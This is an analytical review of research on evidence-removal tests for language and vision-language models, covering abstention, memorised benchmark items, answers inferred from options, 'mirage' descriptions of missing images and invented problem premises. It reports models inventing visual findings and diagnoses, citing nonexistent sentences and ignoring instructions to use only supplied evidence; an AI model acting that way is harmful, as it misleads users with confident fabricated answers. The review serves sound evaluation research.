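Models don't follow the rule closely even when the prompt states it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. Uncertainty about their own knowledge can't fully explain this, because the models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability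 that their answer was correct. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

These results matter for step 3, which treats whether an NEI answer is available as a simple fact about the test. A model may keep its label because the prompt didn't name the alternative clearly enough. Supplying text can also discourage abstention. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when given no documents and 52% when given them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. They suggest that any context makes a model more confident.

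### How much one kept label proves

For these reasons, a kept label is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the six-step argument implies, but it is still some evidence. Its strength depends on how often a model that does use the removed evidence would also keep the label.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 models rely on a shortcut and 100 use the evidence when they have it. After a deletion, 90 of the shortcut users keep the label, and so do 30 of the evidence users, for one of the reasons above. The probability that a model that kept the label relies on a shortcut is then 90 out of 120, or 0.75, up from 0.5 before the test. If, under a better test, 90 shortcut users still keep the label but only 5 evidence users do, the probability becomes 90 out of 95, or about 0.95.

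The probability that a model relied on shortcuts also depends on the starting odds. If only one model in five did so, the same kept label would give a probability of 0.43 in the weaker test and 0.82 in the better one. Repeating the test with other claims helps if the reasons for keeping the label, other than shortcuts, vary from claim to claim. With even starting odds, two kept labels in the weaker test would then raise the probability to 0.9. But if a model keeps its labels because it never took the NEI option into account, the researcher learns almost nothing new from the second result.

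Some test designs make models that use the evidence less likely to keep the correct label after that evidence is removed. Researchers can delete every copy of the fact and ask people who see only the shortened text whether the label can still be inferred. They can use questions with many possible answers, so that a guess rarely matches the original one, and invented people and places, so that the model can't answer from memory. They can also tell the model to answer only from the text and specify what it should reply if the text doesn't contain enough information.

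Pressure to abstain can go too far, however. A kept label's value as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. If a forceful instruction cut them from 90% and 30% to 9% and 3%, most of the suspicious answers would disappear, but each remaining one would still give a probability of 0.75. Moon's 91% abstention rate came from a single line of instructions, so a low rate of kept labels doesn't by itself mean that a test separates the two kinds of model well.

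The example also leaves out models that answer from memory and take no shortcut. Suppose we add 100 of them to the better test, and 90 keep the label because the claims concern real films and the models ignore the instruction to use only the text. Then 185 models keep the label, and 90 of them use a shortcut, so the probability that a model that keeps the label uses a shortcut falls from 0.95 to 0.49.

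## Answers drawn from knowledge acquired in training

Many test claims concern subjects at least as well known as Colombiana, so memory is an obvious possible explanation when a model keeps its label after evidence is removed. Deng and colleagues tested this by continuing to delete evidence until little that was relevant should have remained, and by examining the models' internal activity for signs of remembered facts.

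### Removing whatever the model cites

The model receives a claim and a document divided into numbered sentences. It returns a label and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, then delete whatever the model cites the second time. They repeat this until they have made four rounds of deletions, so the model judges each claim five times.

One claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. When the sentence that establishes this is deleted, a model that depends on the document should switch its label to NEI (not enough information) and keep it. Instead, a small Llama model kept its original label and cited a different sentence, which did not support the claim. In other cases, models kept the original label and cited nothing, or cited a sentence number that did not exist.

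Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct label was NEI before any deletion. Any answer scored as correct after the evidence is removed is therefore a SUPPORT or REFUTE that the model has kept, and an ideal model's accuracy should fall to zero. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ the accuracy after r deletions, the share of accuracy that remains is gᵣ = aᵣ/a₀. They report 1 − g₁ as "immediate sensitivity" and 1 − g₄ as "end-state retention" (a confusing name, since a high score means little was retained). A third score, "ideal offset", is 1 minus the average of a₁ to a₄. It isn't divided by a₀, so a model that answered NEI to everything would get a perfect score.

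The table shows each model's surviving accuracy, calculated from the published scores as a rounded percentage of its accuracy with the full document. Of the three additional datasets, SciFact contains scientific claims, and the other two cover climate and COVID-19.

| Model | FEVER, after 1 deletion | FEVER, after 4 | SciFact, after 4 | Climate-FEVER, after 4 | Check-COVID, after 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
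| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 32 | 7 | 27 | 7 |

The figures after one deletion overstate the problem. On FEVER, the models cited 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so roughly a third of the marked evidence was still there when the researchers asked again. Some surviving labels were probably justified, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated facts and incomplete annotations can leave enough evidence to support a label. No human judged whether the shortened documents were still sufficient, so the experiment relies on steps 1 and 2 of the argument without testing them.

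The figures after four deletions are better evidence, but they are low for most of the models. Deng and colleagues' conclusion that these models rely more on memory than on the evidence therefore seems too strong. After just one deletion, only Llama kept more than half of its accuracy, and two of the four models ended close to zero on every dataset. The later rounds are also not independent tests, because when a model cites nothing, the researchers have nothing to delete and the next round repeats the same input.

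GPT-4o-mini and Llama kept far more of their accuracy on FEVER than on SciFact. We would expect this if the models answered from memory, because FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia and SciFact's come from research papers that fewer people discuss. But Wikipedia pages may also repeat their main facts more often than the abstracts in SciFact do. And FEVER has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen the claims themselves in training.

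### What shared neurons can prove

Step 5 of the argument concerns what a model does when it has the evidence, whereas surviving labels show what it does without it. Deng and colleagues compared the activity of a model's neurons, the small units whose activity makes up its internal computation, when it checked claims with a document and when it relied on general knowledge alone. For each condition, they ranked the neurons by strength of activation and kept the top ones that together made up 90% of the total. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%.

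They interpret the overlap as shared fact-checking behaviour. They attribute the neurons found only in the second condition to knowledge from training, which they say may compete with the evidence.

The comparison can't establish this. Both tasks require the model to read English, understand a claim and produce a label, and a set of neurons that covers 90% of all activation will include many of the neurons involved. Judging whether a 73.3% overlap is high requires knowing the overlap between two unrelated tasks, or between two batches of the same task, and the paper reports neither. The neurons specific to one condition are just as ambiguous, because the two prompts differ in their instructions and length as well as in the need for memory, and any of these differences could activate different neurons.

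A neuron can also be active without affecting the answer, so switching off the neurons specific to general knowledge would be more informative. If the model then answered NEI when the evidence was missing, but still judged claims correctly when it was present, those neurons would be a plausible source of the unchanged labels. If its verdicts on complete documents changed too, that would be evidence for step 5.

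The researchers also measured how deleting evidence changes a model's internal state. They represented the state just before the model answers as a list of numbers, written h₀ with the full document, hᵣ after r deletions, and h_K with only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge. They calculated the cosine between hᵣ − h₀ and h_K − h₀, which is 1 if deletion moves the state exactly towards the general-knowledge state and 0 if the two directions are unrelated.

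On SciFact the average cosine for Llama rose from 0.427 to 0.456, and on FEVER and Check-COVID it rose more sharply. The level means little by itself because both directions start from the same point. Even three unrelated states, equally long and at right angles to one another, would give a cosine of 0.5. The rise is more informative. It could simply reflect the shrinking document, since each deletion makes the input more like one without a document, but the curve was flatter for a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to answer NEI when evidence was missing.

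That difference also has a less interesting explanation. Just before a model answers, its internal state presumably reflects the answer it is about to give. The original Llama often gives a verdict both with a shortened document and with no document, while the retrained version answers NEI to the shortened document. The cosine may therefore reflect the label the model is about to give, which the researchers could already see in the output.

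### Verdicts with the evidence withheld

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, removed all the annotated evidence at once. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a public dataset of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim they prepared two packets of equal size, usually eight passages each. One contained the claim's own evidence and some filler, and the other contained only filler. The filler passages were written for other claims but were similar in wording to the claim being checked.

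The prompt contained unusually explicit instructions to use only the supplied material, "not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge", and answer NEI when evidence was missing or partial. This supports step 3 of the argument about as well as a prompt can.

The researchers ran this condition on two Qwen 3.5 models, with about 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model judged the claims alone.

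| | 9B judge | 27B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims decided without the annotated evidence | 43 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| Verdicts of "refuted" | 32 | 14 |
| Verdicts of "supported" | 11 | 7 |
| Same verdict as with the evidence | 33 | 17 |
| Verdict matches the reference label | 27 | 17 |

Without the evidence, the 27B judge decided 21 claims and the 9B judge 43, but the 27B judge also decided fewer claims when it had the full packets (146 against 203). The 9B judge kept its verdict on 33 claims after the evidence was removed, about 16% of those it had decided with the full packets. The 27B judge kept its verdict on 17, about 12%, so the difference between the judges is smaller than 43 against 21 suggests. The other 10 verdicts from the 9B judge and 4 from the 27B judge don't count as kept, because the same judge had answered differently with the evidence.

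Both judges matched the reference labels much more often than they would have if their verdicts had nothing to do with the claims. Supported and refuted claims each make up 35% of the sample, so unrelated verdicts would match in about 15 of the 9B judge's 43 cases and 7 of the 27B judge's 21. The actual counts were 27 and 17. A stricter comparison is with a coin toss between "supported" and "refuted", assuming the judges decided only claims with one of those reference labels. Coin tosses would match at least 27 of 43 labels about 6% of the time, and at least 17 of 21 about 0.4% of the time. By this standard, the 27B judge probably had some real information about the claims, while the evidence for the 9B judge is weaker.

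A general habit of answering "refuted" can't explain the matches either, because the researchers balanced their sample. Such a habit would help on the whole dataset, where about three in five claims are refuted.

Memory is a likely source of the information, because AVeriTeC is public, the claims came from its training portion, and professional fact-checks of the same claims appeared online. But the information could also have come from the filler passages. Pavlíček and colleagues chose passages on related topics and warn that some may bear on the claim, so they don't treat every decided verdict as an error.

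Misreading is another possibility, and one case from the study shows how it can happen. Besides the single judges, the researchers tested a procedure in which some model roles propose quotations for or against a claim and another role audits them. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One filler passage described a prank website called React 365, which has nothing to do with veganism. The proposing roles quoted it against the claim, the 9B auditor accepted it, and the procedure returned "refuted". (Both single judges correctly answered NEI.)

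With the 9B model in every role, this procedure returned verdicts on 38 claims without the annotated evidence, and 28 of those verdicts matched the reference label. Requiring an accepted quotation for every verdict doesn't rule out the influence of memory, because a model that already rates a claim as false may be more likely to treat a loosely related passage as contradicting it.

The researchers could help tell these explanations apart by repeating each claim with different filler, and once with no passages at all. A verdict that comes from memory should usually stay the same after both changes, while one that comes from a misread passage should change when that passage is removed.

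### Known facts and remembered test items

Even when a verdict certainly comes from memory, the model may have learned either the relevant fact or just the label. It may have learned that Colombiana came out in 2011 without having seen the FEVER claim about it. It may also have seen that claim labeled REFUTES in training, and repeat the label without having learned anything about the film.

Changing the claim can show whether a model knows the fact or remembers only the test item. A model that knows the release year can refute "released in 2001" and support "released in 2011", while one that remembers only the answer to the first claim has no basis for judging the second and may refute it because the two look alike. Remembering test items also inflates scores in a way that knowing facts doesn't, because those exact questions are unlikely to come up outside the test.

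Remembered problems are easier to detect in mathematics, because a problem without its ending usually has no definite answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the beginning of published problems and had them continue the text. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect n-th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question and answered that.

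When given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 math problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. A capable mathematician might guess what a truncated problem would ask, but rarely its exact wording.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, and Llama3.1-8B answered only 2.4%. But Llama answered just 1.6% correctly when it had the complete problems, so removing text could hardly lower its score. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions is a better comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by how much of each problem the model received. The test used 30 problems from each year of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

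| Model and test | Whole problem | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two AIME rows give the clearest evidence. The model scored about the same on both competitions when it had the whole problems. Deleting more than half of the text did not change its score on the 2024 problems but reduced its score on the newer 2025 problems to zero. The nonzero scores represent only four or five correct answers out of 30, but averages over 16 attempts per problem show the same pattern. When the model had only the first 40% of each problem, its average fell from 18.3% to 14.2% in 2024 and from 6.9% to zero in 2025.

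Wu and colleagues conclude that the older problems were in the model's training data. They infer this from the model's behaviour, but it is hard to see how else the model could have reproduced so much missing text exactly.

Unlike in a fact-checking test, nobody told the models to abstain when information was missing, so completing a problem from memory broke no instruction. The experiment shows that the remembered text is available, but not how often a model would use it if told not to. When the researchers put the same truncated MATH-500 problems into Qwen's standard chat format, correct answers with 60% of each problem shown fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. A model that fails to recite a test item in one format may therefore still have it in memory.

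In programming, it is harder to separate knowledge of facts from memory of test items. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, studied SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults that users reported in public software projects. They gave models only the description of a fault, without the project's files or their organisation, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% correct. In a second task, models had to reproduce the corrected function from the fault description and the current file. The paper concludes that memorisation may account for part of the progress on the benchmark.

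A model could arrive at a correct file name in several ways. It may remember the repair for this test item. It may know how a popular project organises its code, as an experienced programmer would, and that knowledge also helps with new faults. Or the description may mention a function or module whose name reveals the file. Measuring the same percentage on projects outside the benchmark would help to establish how often an informed guess can be right.

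*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more discriminating test, which adds information instead of removing it. Human experts divide a fault description into pieces and reveal them one at a time, from general to specific. After each piece, they check whether the model has mentioned any task-specific information not yet in the prompt. If the model describes the details of a repair after seeing only the task's identification number and a vague opening, general knowledge of the project is unlikely to explain it.

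### New facts and invented facts

Researchers can also control what a model could possibly remember by choosing the age of the fact and of the claim separately.

| Test item | Could the model know the fact? | Could it have seen the item? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old fact, claim from a published test | Yes | Yes |
| Old fact, claim written after training ended | Yes | No |
| Event after training ended, new claim | No | No |
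| Invented fact, new claim | No | No |

Suppose a model keeps its label after essential information is removed in 40% of published claims, 30% of new claims about old facts, and 10% of claims about invented facts. If the claims are otherwise comparable, the drop from 40% to 30% estimates the contribution of remembered items, and the drop from 30% to 10% that of known facts. Neither kind of memory can explain the last 10%, which must come from guesses, inferences from the remaining text, or patterns in the claims. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

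It is hard to find sets of problems that are otherwise comparable. Wu and colleagues also used LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B never reproduced the rest and answered only 2% correctly. But it answered only 7% correctly when given the whole problems, so the 2% score is partly due to the problems' difficulty. Difficulty affects the AIME comparison less because the scores on whole problems were similar.

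It can be hard to tell whether a fact is too new for a model to have learned in training, because developers don't always state exactly when their training data ends, and later training may add more recent material. Some new facts are also predictable from old ones. For example, a model whose data ends in 2025 can make a good guess about the city and month of an annual festival's 2026 edition without having read about it.

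Generated items avoid the problem of dates. Wu and colleagues used a program to generate random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. They used these to examine why reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even when the rewards were random. On the new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, which supports the idea that the random rewards had mainly helped the model to retrieve remembered answers. However, evaluating a long expression is a different task from solving a competition problem, so the two tests differ in more than novelty.

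To test fact-checking, a researcher could invent a film, "The Glass Orchard", and pair the claim that it was released on 1st October 2001 with evidence that gives the year as 2011. The model can't have learned the release date in training because the film doesn't exist. If it still answers REFUTES after the year is deleted from the evidence, the researcher can rule out knowledge of the film and look for another cause.

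A model that correctly answers NEI about The Glass Orchard has shown only that it can detect a missing year when it learned nothing relevant in training. It may still answer from memory about Colombiana. Invented facts help isolate the other causes of kept labels, but researchers need to use facts the model learned in training to test whether it can set them aside. They could first ask the model about each fact without any evidence, then compare how often it keeps its label on the facts it got right and on those it didn't.

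### When true knowledge breaks the instruction

If a model told to use only the evidence refutes the shortened Colombiana claim from memory, its verdict is true, but whether the model has made a mistake depends on what the verdict will be used for.

REFUTES is a more useful answer than NEI (not enough information) for someone who wants to know whether to believe the claim. A complete ban on prior knowledge is also impossible to follow, since understanding the evidence requires some knowledge of the world. One can reasonably argue that the model ignored a restriction that made its answer less useful, and that ignoring it doesn't show the model reasons badly.

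But many people who give the instruction are asking about the source, so the truth of the claim doesn't justify the answer. An editor who checks footnotes, for example, wants to know whether the cited source supports a sentence. If the model answers "supported" because the sentence is true, the editor will leave a useless footnote in place. If the editor is comparing several sources, a model that answers from memory each time will make them seem to agree even if none of them addresses the point.

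Answering from memory is also risky because, as Deng and colleagues point out, facts from training can be outdated or inaccurate. A test made up of settled facts hides this risk, since memory and evidence nearly always agree. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) gives an idea of what happens when they don't. It slightly changed the conditions of simple, familiar problems so that the well-known solutions no longer applied. The performance of leading models at the time fell by more than 50%, and extra instructions did not solve the problem. The paper recognises that some models may have taken the changes for typing errors, but a user who meant the new conditions would still have received the wrong answer.

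On balance, answering from memory is a fault when the instruction clearly excludes it and NEI is available, as in the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues. The model has failed to answer the question asked, but this isn't evidence that it reasons badly about the claim. The harm depends largely on whether the user can tell that the answer came from memory. "The text doesn't give the year, but the film came out in 2011" is useful both to the editor and to the person who only wants the truth. With a bare REFUTES, both have to guess its source. A response format with separate fields for what the evidence establishes and what the model believes would remove much of the conflict.

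## Inferring the missing part or inventing it

A model that has no memory of a deleted fact may still infer it from the remaining text, or it may invent it. In either case it can keep its label, and the label can be correct. If the model inferred the fact, step 2 of the argument fails for that item, because the remaining text contained more than the annotators noticed. If the model invented the fact, step 2 can still hold, and any explanation that cites the fact is false.

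### Choosing an answer without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from multiple-choice items. They told the models in the prompt that the question was missing and that they should find the right letter in any way they could. The researchers drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, including history and logic) and Super GPQA (285 graduate-level subjects).

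Every model did better than random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy on ARC was 0.557, while guessing at random among four options would give 0.25. A model would get GPT-5's score if it could identify the answer to 41% of the items and guessed at random on the rest.

The models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step text they write before answering, suggest how they reached their answers. One item had the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model wrote that trees were the only renewable resource and aluminum the only metal. It then wrote that a school test was more likely to ask about renewable resources, and so it chose trees.

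Balepur and colleagues read 180 traces that three of the models wrote for ARC items, some with right answers and some with wrong ones. One researcher sorted the strategies into five kinds. A colleague independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed 93% of the time.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
| --- | --- |
| Recalling a fact | The option "need energy to survive" is a universal truth |
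| Eliminating false options | Spiders don't eat grass, and rabbits don't eat mice |
| Finding patterns among the options | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question must be about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

On ARC, the question a model inferred had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

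The low figures for wrong answers are close to inevitable. If a model settles on aluminum and guesses that the question was "Which of these is a metal?", that question can't match the original, whose answer is trees. The 83% is more informative, but it doesn't show that the model inferred the question before choosing the answer. A model that picked trees as the odd one out, and then looked for a question to fit, would probably have come up with the same question about renewable resources. In the researchers' regression, attempting to infer the question also did not predict success. On ARC, using a shallow cue predicted failure.

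Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw in the model or the test. Recalling facts and ruling out false options are skills the items are meant to measure, and students with partial knowledge use them too. Working out the most plausible missing question is arguably harder than answering it. But they don't defend every strategy. For an item about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options (refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle) belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a kitchen item, the model no longer found the answer.

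Balepur and colleagues' case depends on how far one trusts the models' reasoning traces, which they checked in three ways. The models mostly kept the same answer whether or not they wrote out reasoning. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. On 42 items with planted oddities, such as a duplicated option, the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. The prediction check is weak, because a trace that argues for an option reveals the choice even if the argument didn't produce it. The planted oddities are a better test, but they were conspicuous (one was the option "banana" in a biology item). Balepur and colleagues call the traces soft evidence, which seems about right.

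The models may also have seen some of these published items in training. No inferred question matched an original word for word, which is evidence against recitation, but a model could still remember the gist of an item.

These results don't show that the models failed to notice the missing question, because the prompt told them it had been deleted and required them to answer with a letter. Step 3 of the argument needs a way to abstain, so it doesn't apply here. The experiment does bear on step 2, because it shows that options that look useless on their own can carry a lot of information. On the easier benchmarks, the models still did much better with the question than without it, so they weren't relying on the options alone. On Super GPQA, three models that answered without writing out their reasoning scored about the same in both conditions, so the options may explain most of their score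 with the full input. Writing out the reasoning widened the gap between the two conditions again.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 200 questions about an image without attaching one or telling the models it was missing. A typical question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The models could reply freely, including by pointing out that the image was missing.

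The researchers call it a mirage when a model describes visual details that don't exist without expressing doubt. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this in more than 60% of cases on average. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supported its answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd.

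The measure is a little broader than the definition. GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Any response that did neither counted as a mirage, so a confident answer in general terms would count even if it described nothing visual. The result doesn't seem to be limited to this set of questions, however. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models on a much larger collection of 19,004 samples.

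When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, mirages became more common, and most of the models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that evidence is present, which may make its absence harder to notice. This matters for removal tests in general because researchers often use such instructions to justify step 3. Pavlíček and colleagues used a safer fact-checking prompt, which also specified what to answer when evidence was missing.

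Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat applications than when the researchers used the models through the programming interface. But adding a line stating that the message had one attachment made them reappear.

The researchers used the same false line in a separate test of medical images. They asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including skin moles and heart traces. In total, diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings, and some of the common ones, such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack, call for urgent treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a confident diagnosis of skin cancer. The false line probably made the model less likely to object, so the test doesn't reliably show how often this would happen in practice, but it does show what the model tends to invent when it fails to object.

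### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six published benchmarks with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

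These percentages are hard to interpret because the formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly with images and 50% without them, by guessing at random. Its mirage score would be 62.5%, although it had learned nothing from the text. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, has only yes/no questions about radiology.

We can roughly correct for guessing on MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of them (43.9%) correctly without images and 65.5% with images, for a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing leaves 23.9 and 45.5 points, so the model kept about 52% of its above-chance performance without images, which is still a lot for a test of whether models can interpret medical images.

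The benchmark prompts also told the models that an image was there, and most of the prompts required the model to select exactly one option. The scores therefore can't show whether a model would have abstained if allowed to; they mainly show how much it can get right from the text. The 200 open questions are better evidence about abstention.

Asadi and colleagues took a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Using only the text, it did better on the benchmark's held-out test than all the leading vision-language models, and better than radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developers released it about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions beforehand.

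The radiologists had the X-rays, but unlike the small model, they hadn't studied 100,000 answered questions by the same question writers. From those questions, the model could learn which wordings and kinds of option tended to go with a correct answer. Its success is a serious criticism of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the leading models use the same patterns, since they did not get this training. The small model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, but it invented every visual finding in them, even when its answer was correct.

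### Why an open guess did worse

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. Accuracy fell on all three when they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reason. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without this added text in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. If the model had only been guessing before, telling it to guess shouldn't have made much difference.

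The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question when it is told that the image is gone. If the prompt instead implies that the image is there, they suggest that the model produces a plausible description, drawing on less obvious patterns in the wording or in the benchmark as a whole. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned something about particular benchmarks in training.

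The wording of the prompt could also explain the result. The added text told the model that the image was missing, but it also asked for a guess and a written reason. A model might put less effort into a guess, or handle the request for a reason badly. A prompt that said the image was missing but otherwise asked for the answer in the usual way would help to separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, developers of some benchmarks have asked models to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image, and this method will miss some of them.

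To get a stricter set of questions, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of each of the three benchmarks. Luck accounts for part of the loss. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

The remaining questions give some evidence about step 5, which assumes that the model handles the full input in the same way as the shortened one. In MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, 240 questions were left, all of which GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without images. With images, it answered 15.4% correctly, less than the 20% expected from random choice among five options. It may often have repeated its earlier wrong answer despite having the image. But the score could also be low because the filter keeps unusually hard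 questions and any with a wrong answer key, and the published figures don't show how many answers stayed the same. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and the higher scores with images on the complete benchmarks suggest that models do use them.

### Signs of mirages when the image is present

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for more direct evidence inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They collected two responses to each question, one with the image and one without. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had asked for the missing image or expressed uncertainty without it.

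They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activity. To keep the probes from merely learning which topics go with which label, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for question pairs about the same image where the wording changed the label.

On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, probes trained on these pairs predicted the label with 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen (chance is 50%). A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%. For Qwen, the probes did worse on the other two benchmarks, with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 57% on MedXpertQA. So a model's activity when it has the image contains some information about what it would do without it, at least for radiology.

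This does not show that the model ignored the image. Suppose it recognises a fracture in the scan but could also have guessed the fracture from the question. It would give the same answer with and without the scan and be labelled "mirage-like", even though it had used the scan when it was available. This is again the problem of two sufficient sources, and here it affects the labels the probes depend on. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their findings correlational.

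Probes that used the difference between a model's activity with and without the image had much higher accuracy, reaching 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. However, the labels also come from comparing responses with and without the image, so some of this accuracy is probably built into the method.

The researchers propose that mirages have two causes. In some cases the text is enough to suggest an answer, and the model ignores the image. In others the text is too thin for that, and the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from it. To estimate how much the text helps, they define a Prior Harnessing Index, or PHI:

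PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

A positive value means that the question makes the correct answer more probable even without the image. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, a typical MMMU-Pro question multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3, while a typical VQA-RAD question reduced it by about a third. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD as questions a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA.

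This pattern fits the idea that false images mainly cause the mirages in VQA-RAD, and that the other benchmarks mix the two causes. If so, separating the questions that need an image from those that don't should have made the probes more accurate on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, but it did not. The researchers reply that people and models may need an image for different things. They present the two causes as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the suspected false image inside the model and checking whether the answer changes too.

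### Filling in a deleted premise

Models also invent missing premises in text-only problems. *AbstentionBench* includes many kinds of question that a model should decline to answer, such as unsolved problems and questions with false assumptions, so its overall scores don't measure only the effect of removing evidence. However, four of its 20 datasets contain items that the researchers made by deleting context. For GSM8K-Abstain, GPQA-Abstain and MMLU-Math-Abstain, they removed everything before the final question from published maths and science problems. For MediQ, they removed all the patient information.

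Suppose a problem reads, "A baker sells rolls for $2 each. Tom buys five. How much does he pay?" Deleting the first two sentences leaves only "How much does he pay?" A model can then ask for the price and the number of rolls, or make up both and compute an answer.

The benchmark's best-known finding is about training for step-by-step reasoning, and it comes from comparing two models that had this training with the models they were built from. The table shows each model's average across all the datasets for how often it answered answerable questions correctly and how often it abstained when it should have.

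| Model | Correct answers | Correct abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

The paper reports an average drop in abstention of 24%, which its table shows is in percentage points (20 for one pair and 28 for the other). Abstention also fell on the maths and science datasets, which include the three made by deletion. The reasoning models often invented the missing context and then solved the completed problem. Their traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, so a model could mention that something was missing and still give a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of maths problems.

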